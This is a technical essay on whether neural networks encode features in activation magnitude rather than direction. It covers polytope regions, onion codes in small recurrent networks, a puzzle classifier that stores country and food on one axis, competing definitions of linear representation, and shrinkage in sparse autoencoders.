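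Trained networks vary in how much they depend on their biases. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) found that removing the biases from several ImageNet classifiers reduced their accuracy by less than 1%. Versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 trained without batch normalization were among the networks most robust to rescaled images. So biases make magnitude coding possible, but their presence is weak evidence that a network uses it.

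### Regions along a ray

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) base a general account of meaning on these thresholds in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. The neurons of a ReLU network divide activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, the same neurons are active everywhere, so the later layers act as a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). Crossing a side switches a neuron on or off and changes the map slightly. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps, and that a direction may have different meanings in different groups.

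Along the ray of points au, with a > 0, a neuron in the next layer with weights w and bias b switches on or off at a = −b/(w·u), if that value is positive. If b is zero, the ray never crosses the neuron's boundary. In a network without biases, every region is therefore a cone that starts at the origin, and each ray from the origin stays inside one cone. In the interval readout above, the ray crosses boundaries at 1, 2 and 3, so it passes through four regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) finds that the average number of regions along a line grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

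Black and colleagues tested whether directions keep their meaning by multiplying all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by a constant. This kept the direction of the activation vector the same but changed the network's classification. When they scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They concluded that the view of features as directions needs a "distribution of validity", a range of magnitudes within which a direction represents the right feature. The new class was often related to the old one, so a direction's meaning seems to shift to something related more often than to something unrelated.

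They predicted that polytope boundaries would mark the limits of this range, and that classes would change where boundaries are dense. The prediction was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the origin and the original activation. This was also true along random directions, but not in untrained networks. Above the original magnitude, boundaries became sparser, but the network's predicted class still changed often. They suggest that boundaries mark only the lower limit of the range.

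The predicted class can change along a ray even where region boundaries are sparse. Within one region, the map is affine and includes a constant, so each class score along the ray is a straight line that need not pass through zero, and two such lines can cross. The three linear scores in the softmax example from *Codebook Features* change order in this way without any ReLU. Counting boundaries therefore misses some of the ways magnitude can change a result.

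The choice of network may matter too. Black and colleagues note that the PyTorch version of InceptionV1 has batch normalization and the original does not. If they scaled activations in the PyTorch version, some of the effect could come from the constants that batch normalization adds. Versions without batch normalization are more robust to rescaling, which is consistent with this, but that result is for rescaled images, not hidden layers.

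Commenters on the online version of the paper objected that scaling activations beyond their normal range gives later layers inputs they weren't trained on, so errors are to be expected. Black and colleagues accept this in the paper, but reply that the standard account of features as directions doesn't specify where the normal range ends. Commenters also objected that this account already allows for nonlinearity, since a layer can turn meaningful directions into new ones, partly through the ReLUs in between. They added that the normalization in transformers would make it hard to maintain meanings that depend on an activation vector's overall length.

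A later critique, *On polytopes*, argues that individual polytopes are mostly noise. If someone approximates a sine curve by joining randomly chosen points with straight lines, the lengths of the lines reveal almost nothing about the curve. Only the average density of the joints is useful, because an accurate approximation needs more joints where the curve bends sharply. On this view, polytope density is a rough measure of how curved the network's function is, and a better measure could replace it.

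Results from language models support the idea that most boundaries are unimportant. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually replaced the activation vector for one prompt with that for another. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. There was only one jump, although hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign along the way. A single threshold in a large network is therefore weak evidence of where meaning changes. However, these paths ran between two activation vectors rather than outwards along one direction.

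Black and colleagues also looked for directions whose meaning changes, and mostly failed to find them. In the fourth layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, directions from a standard factorization method seemed to have one meaning each, even though activations near them lay in many polytopes. But they compared activations with these directions by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the comparison could not have separated inputs by magnitude. Their clusters of similar inputs are also limited evidence for magnitude coding, because they grouped whole activation vectors, and similar inputs are expected to have similar vectors. As one commenter suggested, separate clusters of projections on a single direction, each with a clear meaning, would be much stronger evidence.

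## Two small networks that store different things at different strengths

Researchers have found magnitude codes in at least two small trained networks, and editing the activations confirmed that later computation uses these codes. In a recurrent network that repeats sequences of symbols, distance along a symbol's direction encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. In a small text classifier, two unrelated labels share almost the same axis.

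### Repeating a sequence from one vector

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single activation vector, called its state. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens from a set of 30 symbols. A start signal follows the last token, and the network must then output the sequence in order. Its only input at each output step is the token it has just produced, so the state at the end of the input must contain every token and its position. Networks with 48-entry states repeated 95% of new sequences without error, those with 64 entries 97%, and those with 128 or more practically all.

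The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update their state h by the rule

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here u_t is a candidate vector that depends on the new token and the old state, z_t is a list of gate values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gate value near 1 overwrites the old entry, and a value near 0 keeps it. In the networks with 1,024 entries, different gates close sharply at different times, so each position in the sequence gets its own entries. In the networks with 64 entries, all the gates close gradually and together.

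Closing the gates gradually gives each position its own scale. If the gates are 1, 0.1 and 0.01 at three successive steps, and the candidate vector depends only on the token, the first token has a weight of 1 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 in the final state, the second 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 and the third 0.01. These weights are close to the gate values. If the gates stayed at one value instead, the latest token would have the largest weight, because each update shrinks the weights of older tokens.

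If two symbols have directions A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the sequence A, B, A produces the final state 1·A + 0.1·B + 0.01·A = (1.01, 0.1) with the rounded scales. The output classifier picks the symbol whose direction has the largest dot product with the state. That symbol becomes the next input, and the network subtracts its direction from the state at the matching scale.

| Output step | State (projection on A, projection on B) | Output | Subtracted |
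|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.01, 0.1) | A | 1 × A |
| 2 | (0.01, 0.1) | B | 0.1 × B |
| 3 | (0.01, 0) | A | 0.01 × A |

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because decoding peels off one layer at a time. A projection of 1 on A's direction means A came first, 0.1 means it came second, and 1.01 means it came first and third. This is the same kind of code as the steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the previous section, but with powers of ten instead of powers of two. The choice of symbol depends only on which projection is largest, so the last token is as easy to decode as the first despite its small projection, as long as noise and the classifier's biases are even smaller.

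The scales can be less than ten times apart. Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model in which each token's scale is 0.4 times the previous one. The ratio has to be below one half, because otherwise the later tokens can together outweigh the current one. If an A has a scale of 1 and the ratio is 0.4, any number of Bs after it add up to less than 0.67. With a ratio of 0.6, three Bs add up to 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, so the classifier outputs B first. All five training runs of the toy model reached perfect accuracy. Because its scaling was fixed by design, this shows that the scheme works but doesn't show that a GRU learns it.

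### Editing the stored sequence

To find out what the GRUs had learned, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace stored tokens by editing the final state. They counted an edit as successful if the network then output exactly the intended sequence.

Two of the edits assume a linear code. They rotate the state, assign each rotated coordinate to at most one position, and copy the coordinates for a chosen position from the state for another sequence. One version looks for a separate subspace for each token, and the other for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The magnitude-based edit instead learns one vector e for each symbol and a scale s_j for each position j:

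h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

The parameters g, γ, β and b are learned too, and γ sets how quickly the scale decays.

| Entries in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear edit, pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude-based edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

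At 64 entries, the magnitude-based edit succeeds in 87% of cases, while the linear edits almost never succeed. Fixing γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, lowers its success rate to 21%. But the magnitude-based edit also works 94% of the time at 1,024 entries, where each position has its own linear subspace, so its success alone does not prove a magnitude code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works in the large networks because their gates also close in order. The edit learns a separate decay rate for each entry of the state, and a mixture of fast and slow decays can imitate gates that close one after another.

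The failure of the linear edits, the pattern of the gates, and a set of probes also support a magnitude code in the small networks. From the final state of the 64-entry networks, a linear probe that predicted all the tokens at once recovered 1% of sequences, and a small nonlinear network recovered 4%. A new GRU decoder recovered 98% when it received its own outputs and 25% when it did not. A probe that repeatedly finds the strongest token and subtracts it recovered 97%. A standard nonlinear probe can therefore miss information that is almost completely recoverable, so its failure is weak evidence that a network has not stored the information.

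Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of dimensions, but their control experiment shows that this is only part of the explanation. A linear code has to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 combinations of symbol and position in 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30 directions at different scales. Yet GRUs of the same size, trained without feeding their outputs back in, repeated every sequence correctly. In these networks, the linear edit for pairs succeeded 95% of the time and the magnitude-based edit only 41%. So 64 dimensions are enough for a linear solution, and the onion code appears only when feedback lets the network subtract one layer at a time. The number of dimensions does seem to be the limit at 48, where GRUs without feedback performed much worse than those with it.

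The code also gives no direct access to, say, the fifth token, because the network must first remove the stronger ones. It therefore suits sequences that a network reads out in order or in reverse. Rounding limits how long those sequences can be. At a ratio of 0.4, the ninth token is about 1/1,500 as strong as the first, while the 16-bit format bf16 rounds each number to within about 0.4%. GRUs still learned the code easily in this format, perhaps because many entries of the state hold redundant copies. Csordás and colleagues leave open how much the code can store.

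### Country and food on one axis

The text classifier comes from *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a competition set by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety. A small pretrained language model turns a short text into 384 numbers, and five further layers turn these into eight yes-or-no answers, such as whether the text is a question or mentions food, a country or a person. At one layer with 64 neurons, all but one of the eight features have a direction. Entrants had to find the exception and explain how the network represents it.

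The exception is "country". One entrant compared linear and nonlinear probes by their AUC, the probability that a random text with the feature scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes scored at least 0.995 on the other seven features but 0.487 on country, where a small neural network scored 0.987. The information is therefore present, but no single threshold along any direction extracts it.

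A quadratic probe can show what shape the code has. To a linear probe's score w·x + b for an activation vector x, it adds a weighted sum of all products of two entries:

score = xᵀAx + w·x + b

The symmetric matrix A holds the weights of the products. Along a single direction with projection p, the score is ap² + cp + b. If a is negative, the score can be positive only between two values of p, which makes the probe an interval readout. For example, 2.25 − p² is positive when p is between −1.5 and 1.5.

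The 64 neurons give 2,080 products, so the entrant first reduced the activations to the eight directions along which they varied most, which leaves 36. The probe then reached an AUC of 0.973 on country. The eigenvectors of A are the axes along which the probe's output curves, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply it curves. A single large eigenvalue means that the feature occupies a band along one axis, or the two regions outside a band. Two large eigenvalues of the same sign mean an ellipse. Two of opposite sign mean a saddle, which would result if the feature were present when exactly one of two other features is. Here the largest eigenvalue in magnitude was −8.47 and the next was −2.58, so most of the curvature was along one axis, and the negative sign means that country texts lie near the middle of that axis.

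That axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe's food direction. The squared projection onto the food direction alone predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. The sign of the projection therefore gives the food label, and its distance from zero gives the country label.

| Projection on the food direction | Food | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Far below zero | No | No |
| Just below zero | No | Yes |
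| Just above zero | Yes | Yes |
| Far above zero | Yes | No |

A correlation between the labels does not explain this. In a sample of 1,500 texts, food appeared in 49% of those that mentioned a country and 51% of those that did not. The entrant also tested whether country was a logical combination of two other labels, but the best of 63 combinations matched it only 51% of the time.

The order of the four levels makes this code easier to read than the previous section's code for features A and B, where detecting A required detecting B first. Here, country can be detected by checking a single interval. Neighbouring levels also differ in only one label, so confusing them causes one error, whereas confusing levels 1 and 2 in the earlier code gets both labels wrong. Steering along the food direction would still have a confusing side effect, because a text with neither label would first gain the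 country label, then gain food, and then lose country.

A single axis is a slight simplification. Another entrant found a plane in which direction from the centre encodes the combination of food and sentiment, and distance encodes country. Projecting onto the best single axis predicted country with 94.7% accuracy, and using the plane raised this to 97.3%. The points in this plane form a disc, which from the side looks roughly like the band along the food axis.

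The same entrant tested whether the classifier uses distance from the centre by moving activations inwards or outwards in this plane without changing anything else. Moving activations for texts without a country inwards made the classifier report a country in 82% of cases. Moving activations for texts with a country outwards made it stop reporting one in 99% of cases. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases. This applies the scaling test to a plane, and the meaning changes while the direction from the centre stays the same. The next layer reads out this distance using neurons that each switch on beyond a line on one side of the centre, so their summed output grows with distance from it.

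The quadratic probe is a useful check for interval codes, but its score can change sign at most twice along a single direction. It therefore cannot isolate feature A in the earlier code, because A is present at every other level. Isolating A would require a cubic term.

### Where the two codes came from

BlueDot almost certainly built the country code into the classifier. The puzzle's introduction reads, "Most neural networks represent features linearly in their activations. Ours doesn't." BlueDot also challenges entrants there to train a model with an even weirder representation, but does not describe there how it trained its own.

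The network contains further evidence of design. Just before the ReLU at the puzzle's layer, a linear probe can still detect country, almost entirely from 53 neurons whose values are negative for nearly every text. The ReLU sets these to zero and leaves only the code based on distance. One layer later, country is linearly readable again. One entrant suspected that training penalized linear probes at exactly the puzzle's layer, which would explain this pattern. A shortage of neurons would not explain it, since 64 neurons have ample room for eight features. The classifier therefore shows that training can produce a magnitude code and a working readout for it, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens without such pressure. The GRUs are better evidence of that, because nothing in their training rewarded a nonlinear code as such.

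The two networks also differ in whether the meaning of a level can be guessed from the levels on either side of it. Country is an identity by this interpolation criterion, because neither outer band has a country and nothing about them suggests that the middle band does. The scale of a symbol in a GRU is closer to a quantity, because someone who knew that 1 means first and 0.01 means third could guess that 0.1 means second. Repeated symbols disturb this order, since 0.11 means second and third but lies between the levels for second and first.

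### A partial code for speech sounds

A third trained network, the speech-sound model in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, uses magnitude for part of the same job as the GRUs. The model is an LSTM, another gated recurrent network, which earlier researchers had trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words sound by sound. The vector for each sound is the network's state after the sound minus its state before it, and these vectors both shrink and rotate at later positions.

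The experiments then replaced one sound in the stored word and checked whether the network produced the new sequence. An edit that combined shrinking with a steady rotation worked better than both the original magnitude-based edit and an edit of linear subspaces, even though it had fewer learned parameters than the magnitude-based one. A control experiment showed that the advantage came from the rotation. Edits also failed more often when the result broke the sound patterns of English, an effect that tests on random sequences cannot show.

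Once the direction rotates, the positions no longer share one direction, so this is only partly magnitude coding. The GRUs may have a milder version of this property, since the edit allows each entry of the state to decay at its own rate. If one entry is multiplied by 0.4 at each step and another by 0.5, a vector that starts midway between their axes turns by about 35 degrees over eight steps.

### Larger transformers

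Csordás and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, though whether it is one depends on how "linear" is defined. They suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, because large language models also have to fit many features into a relatively small residual stream, but they did not test this. Their experiments included no language models, and the layers stand for positions in a sequence. Later summaries have sometimes gone further than these experiments support. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), for example, attributes the finding to "recurrent networks and reduced-scale LLMs" and describes the layers as qualitatively different classes.

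There are reasons to doubt that the result carries over to transformers. A GRU must store the whole sequence in one state, whereas a transformer keeps separate activation vectors for earlier tokens and can retrieve them through attention. A transformer also feeds its outputs back as inputs, but each new token starts its own residual stream, so there is no shared state from which to peel off a layer. Transformers also have normalization layers that rescale vectors before each readout, a step missing from both the GRUs and the puzzle's five layers.

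In one transformer, some attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) write a second copy of a token's position into the residual stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) checked whether these heads encode position in the length of the vector they write, and found that they do not. They write position as a smooth curve in two dimensions, and the correlation between length and position was at most 0.31 in absolute value.

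## Whether definitions of linear representation can include magnitude coding

The onion code satisfies the best-known definition of a linear representation, from Elhage and colleagues, although Csordás and colleagues hold that it falls outside the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues require only that an activation vector be a weighted sum of feature vectors, and an onion state is a sum of token vectors, each multiplied by the scale for its position. Other definitions add conditions that the onion code does not meet, so whether magnitude coding counts as linear depends on the definition.

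### Conditions in four definitions

Elhage and colleagues probably meant each feature in the weighted sum to have its own direction, but their formula also holds when two features share a direction. They add that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features".

In a July 2024 Anthropic note, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah argued that this definition mixes two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah kept only the second claim and split it into two conditions. The first, composition as addition, is that a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, is that it represents a stronger feature with a longer vector in the same direction. Olah also considered requiring that a linear function recover each feature's intensity up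 to some noise, but was unsure whether this belonged in the definition.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch start instead from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues summarize this definition as three conditions: the differences between the pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a steering vector can change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the definition for yes-or-no attributes and includes a selectivity condition, under which adding a multiple of one attribute's direction leaves the probability of other attributes unchanged. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theory covers only a model's last layer, so these conditions apply to hidden layers only by analogy.

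Garg and colleagues use "linear representation" for the weighted sum alone and "linear accessibility" for the further condition that probe vectors recover each feature's value to within a fixed error. They note that earlier work often treated the two as equivalent.

### Testing three magnitude codes

In the A-and-B code, feature A adds 1 to the projection a and feature B adds 2, so a is the weighted sum A + 2B. Composition as addition can still hold even though the two vectors are parallel, because Olah treats near-orthogonality as sufficient but not necessary for it. Intensity as scaling fails because doubling the vector for A gives the vector for B.

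A is also hard to read with a linear probe. For both features, the best probe multiplies a by 1/3, which gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 at the four levels. These outputs are never more than 1/3 away from the true value of B, but they are up to 2/3 away from the true value of A. A threshold at 1.5 detects B perfectly, but no threshold detects A. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to a probe barely raises the number of yes-or-no features a layer can store, because a threshold on the probe's output is equivalent to a threshold on the dot product. For the same reason, no single ReLU neuron can detect A. The A-and-B code is thus a small example of linear representation without linear accessibility.

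The onion code behaves in the same way. For two-symbol sequences of X and Y, with scale 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second, the projections on the direction of X are 1.1 for XX, 1 for XY, 0.1 for YX and 0 for YY. A threshold of 0.5 shows whether the first symbol is X. But the second symbol is X when the projection is 1.1 or 0.1, and Y when it is 1 or 0, so no threshold can identify it. The projection on Y doesn't help, because it is always 1.1 minus the projection on X.

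BlueDot's classifier uses a different kind of code, in which the sign of the projection p gives the food label and its distance from zero gives the country label. In a version simplified to four levels, p is −2 for neither label, −1 for country alone, 1 for both and 2 for food alone. Adding a country raises p by 1 if the text does not mention food and lowers it by 1 if it does. No fixed vector for country can do both, so this is the only one of the three codes that is not a weighted sum of its labels. A single threshold can still read the food label, so a feature can be linearly accessible even when the code as a whole is not a linear representation. Garg and colleagues leave open when this is possible in general.

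| Condition | A-and-B code | Onion code | Food-and-country code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature vectors add | Pass: a = A + 2B | Pass: the state is a sum of scaled token vectors | Fail: the effect of country depends on food |
| Scaling changes only intensity | Fail: twice A is B | Fail: the scale gives the position | Fail: doubling −1 removes country |
| A linear readout works | Pass for B, fail for A | Pass for the first token, fail for later ones | Pass for food, fail for country |
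| Differences share a subspace | Pass: all lie on one line | Pass: the same token swap gives parallel differences at every position | Pass, but the differences for country point both ways |
| Steering changes only the target | Fail: works only with the right step length | Fail: works only with the right step length | Fail: the same step can add or remove country |

The weighted sum alone therefore admits the A-and-B code and the onion code. Olah's two conditions and those of Park, Choe and Veitch exclude all three codes. Csordás and colleagues use a stricter reading than the weighted sum, in which each position has its own subspace and can be read out independently. Their result is a counterexample under that reading but not under the formula of Elhage and colleagues.

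### Redefining the feature

Elhage and colleagues remark that one can also see nonlinear codes as linear ones "with more exotic features". For example, their scheme for packing two values x and y into one number adds x rounded down to a fixed fraction of y. This number is a weighted sum of the features if they include "x rounded down" instead of x.

The same move works for the food-and-country code. Let F be 1 if the text mentions food, and let E be 1 if it mentions exactly one of food and a country. Then

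p = −2 + 3F + E

gives all four levels correctly. The constant −2 only shifts the zero point, which Olah allows. With these features the code is additive and has the same form as the A-and-B code, with steps of 1 and 3.

This redefinition makes the code additive but no easier to read. E is 0 at −2, 1 at −1, 0 at 1 and 1 at 2, so it alternates along the axis, while country occupies a single band. A similar redefinition worked much better in the Othello network. A stone is black if either it belongs to the current player or the current player is white, but not both. Replacing colour with ownership made linear probes almost perfectly accurate. That redefinition therefore led to a successful prediction, whereas E only describes the four levels after the fact.

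Another option is to define the feature as the squared projection, p², which is small for texts that mention a country. This definition makes country a matter of degree, but it loses the prediction that a fixed steering vector has a consistent effect. Adding 1 to p lowers p² from 4 to 1 if p is −2 but raises it from 1 to 4 if p is 1, so the same vector adds a country to one text and removes one from another. The definition also loses the prediction that one neuron in the next layer can select the feature, because detecting distance from zero on both sides takes at least two ReLU neurons.

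For the A-and-B code, one could define the feature as the number A + 2B. This number satisfies every condition in the table, and the projection gives its value. But the account then predicts nothing about A or B separately, even if later layers use them for unrelated purposes.

### Treating the levels as one multidimensional feature

Olah's conditions allow multidimensional features, such as the circle of weekdays. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, and moving along that ray changes only the intensity. Changing the meaning, for example from Tuesday to Wednesday, requires changing the angle. Under these conditions, different magnitudes along one ray therefore cannot represent different values of a multidimensional feature.

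Allowing a shifted zero point does not make the A-and-B code fit the definition, because scaling from the new zero would have to preserve meaning. If zero lay one unit to the side of the line, the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 would differ in angle, at 0, 45, 63 and 72 degrees. But doubling the point (1, 1), which means A, gives (2, 2), which the readout decodes as B because it uses only the first coordinate and has fixed biases.

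In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a quantity in a real language model that fits the multidimensional account. Claude 3.5 Haiku must track the number of characters in the current line to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, which on its own would suggest a single axis. Removing the six dimensions increased the model's prediction error substantially only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for one count with that for another, within those dimensions, changed where the model broke lines.

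In this account, the nearest point on the curve gives the model's estimate of the count, and the length of the vector in the six dimensions gives its confidence. Quantity and strength are therefore separate, as Olah's conditions require. Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension is not expressive enough for such counts. The model's use of the curve suggests one reason. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the line width, so that the dot product is large when the two numbers differ by a particular amount. If both numbers lay on one axis, their product would grow with the numbers instead of peaking at that difference.

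The multidimensional account is less natural for the codes in the table. Olah suggests continuity as a reason to treat several values as one feature, for example if the model represents midnight on Tuesday as between Tuesday and Wednesday. There is no comparable intermediate value between A and B. An experimenter who groups the levels anyway can still replace the whole projection without disturbing orthogonal directions, but can no longer predict that A and B can change independently or that a larger projection means more of the same thing.

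### Applying an invertible map first

A third way to include magnitude coding is to transform the activation vector into new variables and require linearity only in those variables. Csordás and colleagues describe such a map for the onion code. It identifies each token by repeated peeling, lists the tokens' vectors at full size, and adds whatever remains of the state as a last entry. Only the forward map is nonlinear, since the inverse just multiplies each vector by its scale and adds everything up. The map isn't perfectly invertible, because the probe that identifies the tokens sometimes makes mistakes.

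With this map, each position becomes a separate variable that an experimenter can edit without affecting the others. But the description is more complicated, because the map needs a vector for every token, a rule for the scales and a probe, whereas an ordinary linear feature is just one vector. It also no longer predicts that the next layer can read a variable directly.

The choice of map is part of the hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Treating representations as the same when they are related by an invertible linear map is a small assumption. Elhage and colleagues note that applying such a map to word embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow leaves the model's output unchanged. One cannot build the inverse of a nonlinear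 map into the weights this way, so treating the map's output as equivalent to the original activation is a substantial assumption.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) test whether a network implements an algorithm by mapping its activations to new variables, replacing one variable with its value from another input, and mapping back. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output then matches the algorithm's. They prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every network matches every algorithm, provided the network solves the task and meets some fairly mild conditions, such as giving different inputs different activations.

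Their experiments show that training can find such maps even when the network does not solve the task. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the algorithm used the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached a 100% match on language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. If arbitrary maps are allowed, we can no longer predict that a trained network will pass the test and a random one will fail.

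Nonlinear maps can still be useful despite this result. The proof relies on a map that uses complete information about the network and its inputs, and it doesn't guarantee that the map will work on new inputs. The onion account is much more constrained, and it worked on sequences outside the training data. The corresponding edit also did much worse on small GRUs trained without feedback, which use a linear code. Such failures matter because we can't use a map that fits every network to tell which code a particular network uses.

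Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't fully prevent false findings either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical language model in which one direction distinguishes "man" from "woman" and an unrelated direction switches a later verb between "is" and "are". An experimenter can choose a direction halfway between them and copy the activation's component along it from a sentence about a woman to one about a man. The difference in gender then pushes the activation along the verb direction, so gender appears to control the verb's number. The researchers found such false features with linear maps in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a feature.

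### Whether the hypothesis can be refuted

If researchers can always redefine the feature or add another map, no experiment can count against linear representation. Lee and colleagues raise a similar objection to the weak form of the hypothesis, which covers only some features. They argue that its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

Their remedy is for each claim to specify the model, the location in the model, the feature, the dataset, a measure of error and a tolerance. The network represents the feature linearly if some linear function of the activation vector, plus a constant, predicts the feature within the tolerance. The claim that the network uses this representation is separate, and testing it requires an intervention.

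At the puzzle's layer, BlueDot's classifier represents food linearly but not country. One layer later, it represents country linearly too. Substituting p² for country does not make the representation at the puzzle's layer linear, because p² is not a linear function of p.

Whether a feature counts as linearly represented depends as much on the error tolerance as on the feature. If the four combinations in the A-and-B code are equally common, the best linear prediction has a mean squared error of 0.05 for B and 0.20 for A, while always guessing one half gives 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.1, only B qualifies, but with a tolerance of 0.25, even a constant guess does. The result also depends on the dataset, since A can be predicted linearly without error if B never occurs.

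Requiring claims to be specific does not rule out every redefinition. A + 2B still counts as linearly represented, since the projection equals A + 2B. But the claim that the network represents A + 2B linearly is now separate from the claim that it represents A linearly, and evidence for the first cannot support the second.

A broad definition of linear representation is acceptable, because definitions are neither true nor false, and Olah expects these definitions to change as researchers learn more. But a broad definition does not justify the predictions of a narrow one. For example, calling the onion code linear because it is a sum gives no reason to expect a linear probe to find its fifth token.

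### What linearity still predicts

Even where scaling and linear reading fail, addition usefully predicts that a feature contributes the same vector whatever else is present. This is why the onion edit can replace a token without changing the rest of the sequence. In BlueDot's classifier, by contrast, no fixed vector can add a country to every text.

A counterexample for one feature also does not weaken the evidence for other features. In BlueDot's classifier, ordinary linear probes were enough for every feature except country.

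The argument that networks have to unpack nonlinear codes before using them also still has some support. Elhage and colleagues think such codes would be a fundamental problem for interpretability only if a network did complex computation without unpacking them, and they consider that unlikely. BlueDot's classifier fits this view because country is linearly readable again after one layer, although BlueDot probably designed it that way. The GRUs fit less well because they never unpack the whole sequence at once, though peeling is a fairly simple computation.

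The linear hypothesis is a good starting point because its tests can fail. Csordás and colleagues tried the two linear edits first. They examined the gates and found the onion code only after both edits failed in the smallest networks.

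## How faithfully sparse autoencoders measure strength

Most directions that researchers study in language models come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so a search for magnitude codes would usually start from SAE activation values. These values are only estimates. The original training method makes them systematically too small, and later methods replace this bias with other errors, mostly in weak activations.

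### Why a penalty on size causes shrinkage

An SAE should reconstruct each activation vector with few active latents. Gradient descent cannot reduce the number of active latents directly, because that number changes in jumps. Early SAEs instead penalized the sum of the activation values, which is called an L1 penalty. Take a single latent whose decoder direction has length one, and let a be the true coefficient of that direction. Training then chooses the activation value z that minimizes

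(a − z)² + λz

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, the best non-negative choice is z = 0.

With λ = 0.5, the autoencoder measures a true value of 1 as 0.75 and a true value of 3 as 2.75. Both lose 0.25, which is a quarter of the weaker value but only a twelfth of the stronger one, so the ratio between them rises from 3 to about 3.67. It measures a true value of 0.2 as 0.

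Shrinkage turns levels of 1, 2 and 3 into 0.75, 1.75 and 2.75. The gaps between them stay the same, so shrinkage alone would not merge the evenly spaced levels of a magnitude code. It would distort the onion code of Csordás and colleagues much more. If each position has 0.4 times the scale of the one before, the levels are 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on. Even with λ = 0.1, the reading would be 0.014 for the fourth position and zero for all later ones.

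Adding λ/2 back to every active latent would correct the single-latent case, but not the general one. If two latents with overlapping decoder directions are active together, each shrinks by λ/(2(1 + c)), where c is the dot product of the directions. With λ = 0.5, the shrinkage is 0.16 for c = 0.6 and 0.5 for c = −0.5, so the correction depends on which other latents are active. An encoder without a bias also can't subtract a constant and can only multiply by a factor. If true values of 1 and 3 are equally common, the best factor is 0.9, which gives 0.9 and 2.7 and preserves their ratio.

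Statisticians already knew about this effect from the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with raising awareness of it in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey proposed fine-tuning the decoder after training to compensate for it.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage with a factor γ, chosen so that dividing all reconstructions by γ minimizes the error. A value below 1 means the reconstructions are too short. In their experiments on a one-layer language model, γ fell as λ rose. But γ depends mostly on strong activations. In the example with true values of 1 and 3, γ is 0.90 if both are equally common, even though the weaker value shrinks by 25%.

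### Selecting latents without shrinking them

Shrinkage arises because one number decides whether a latent is active and also says how active it is. The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues splits these jobs. For a centred activation vector h and a latent with encoder direction w, it computes

- gate: g = 1 if w·h + b₁ > 0, otherwise 0
- magnitude: m = relu(s(w·h) + b₂)
- activation value: z = g · m

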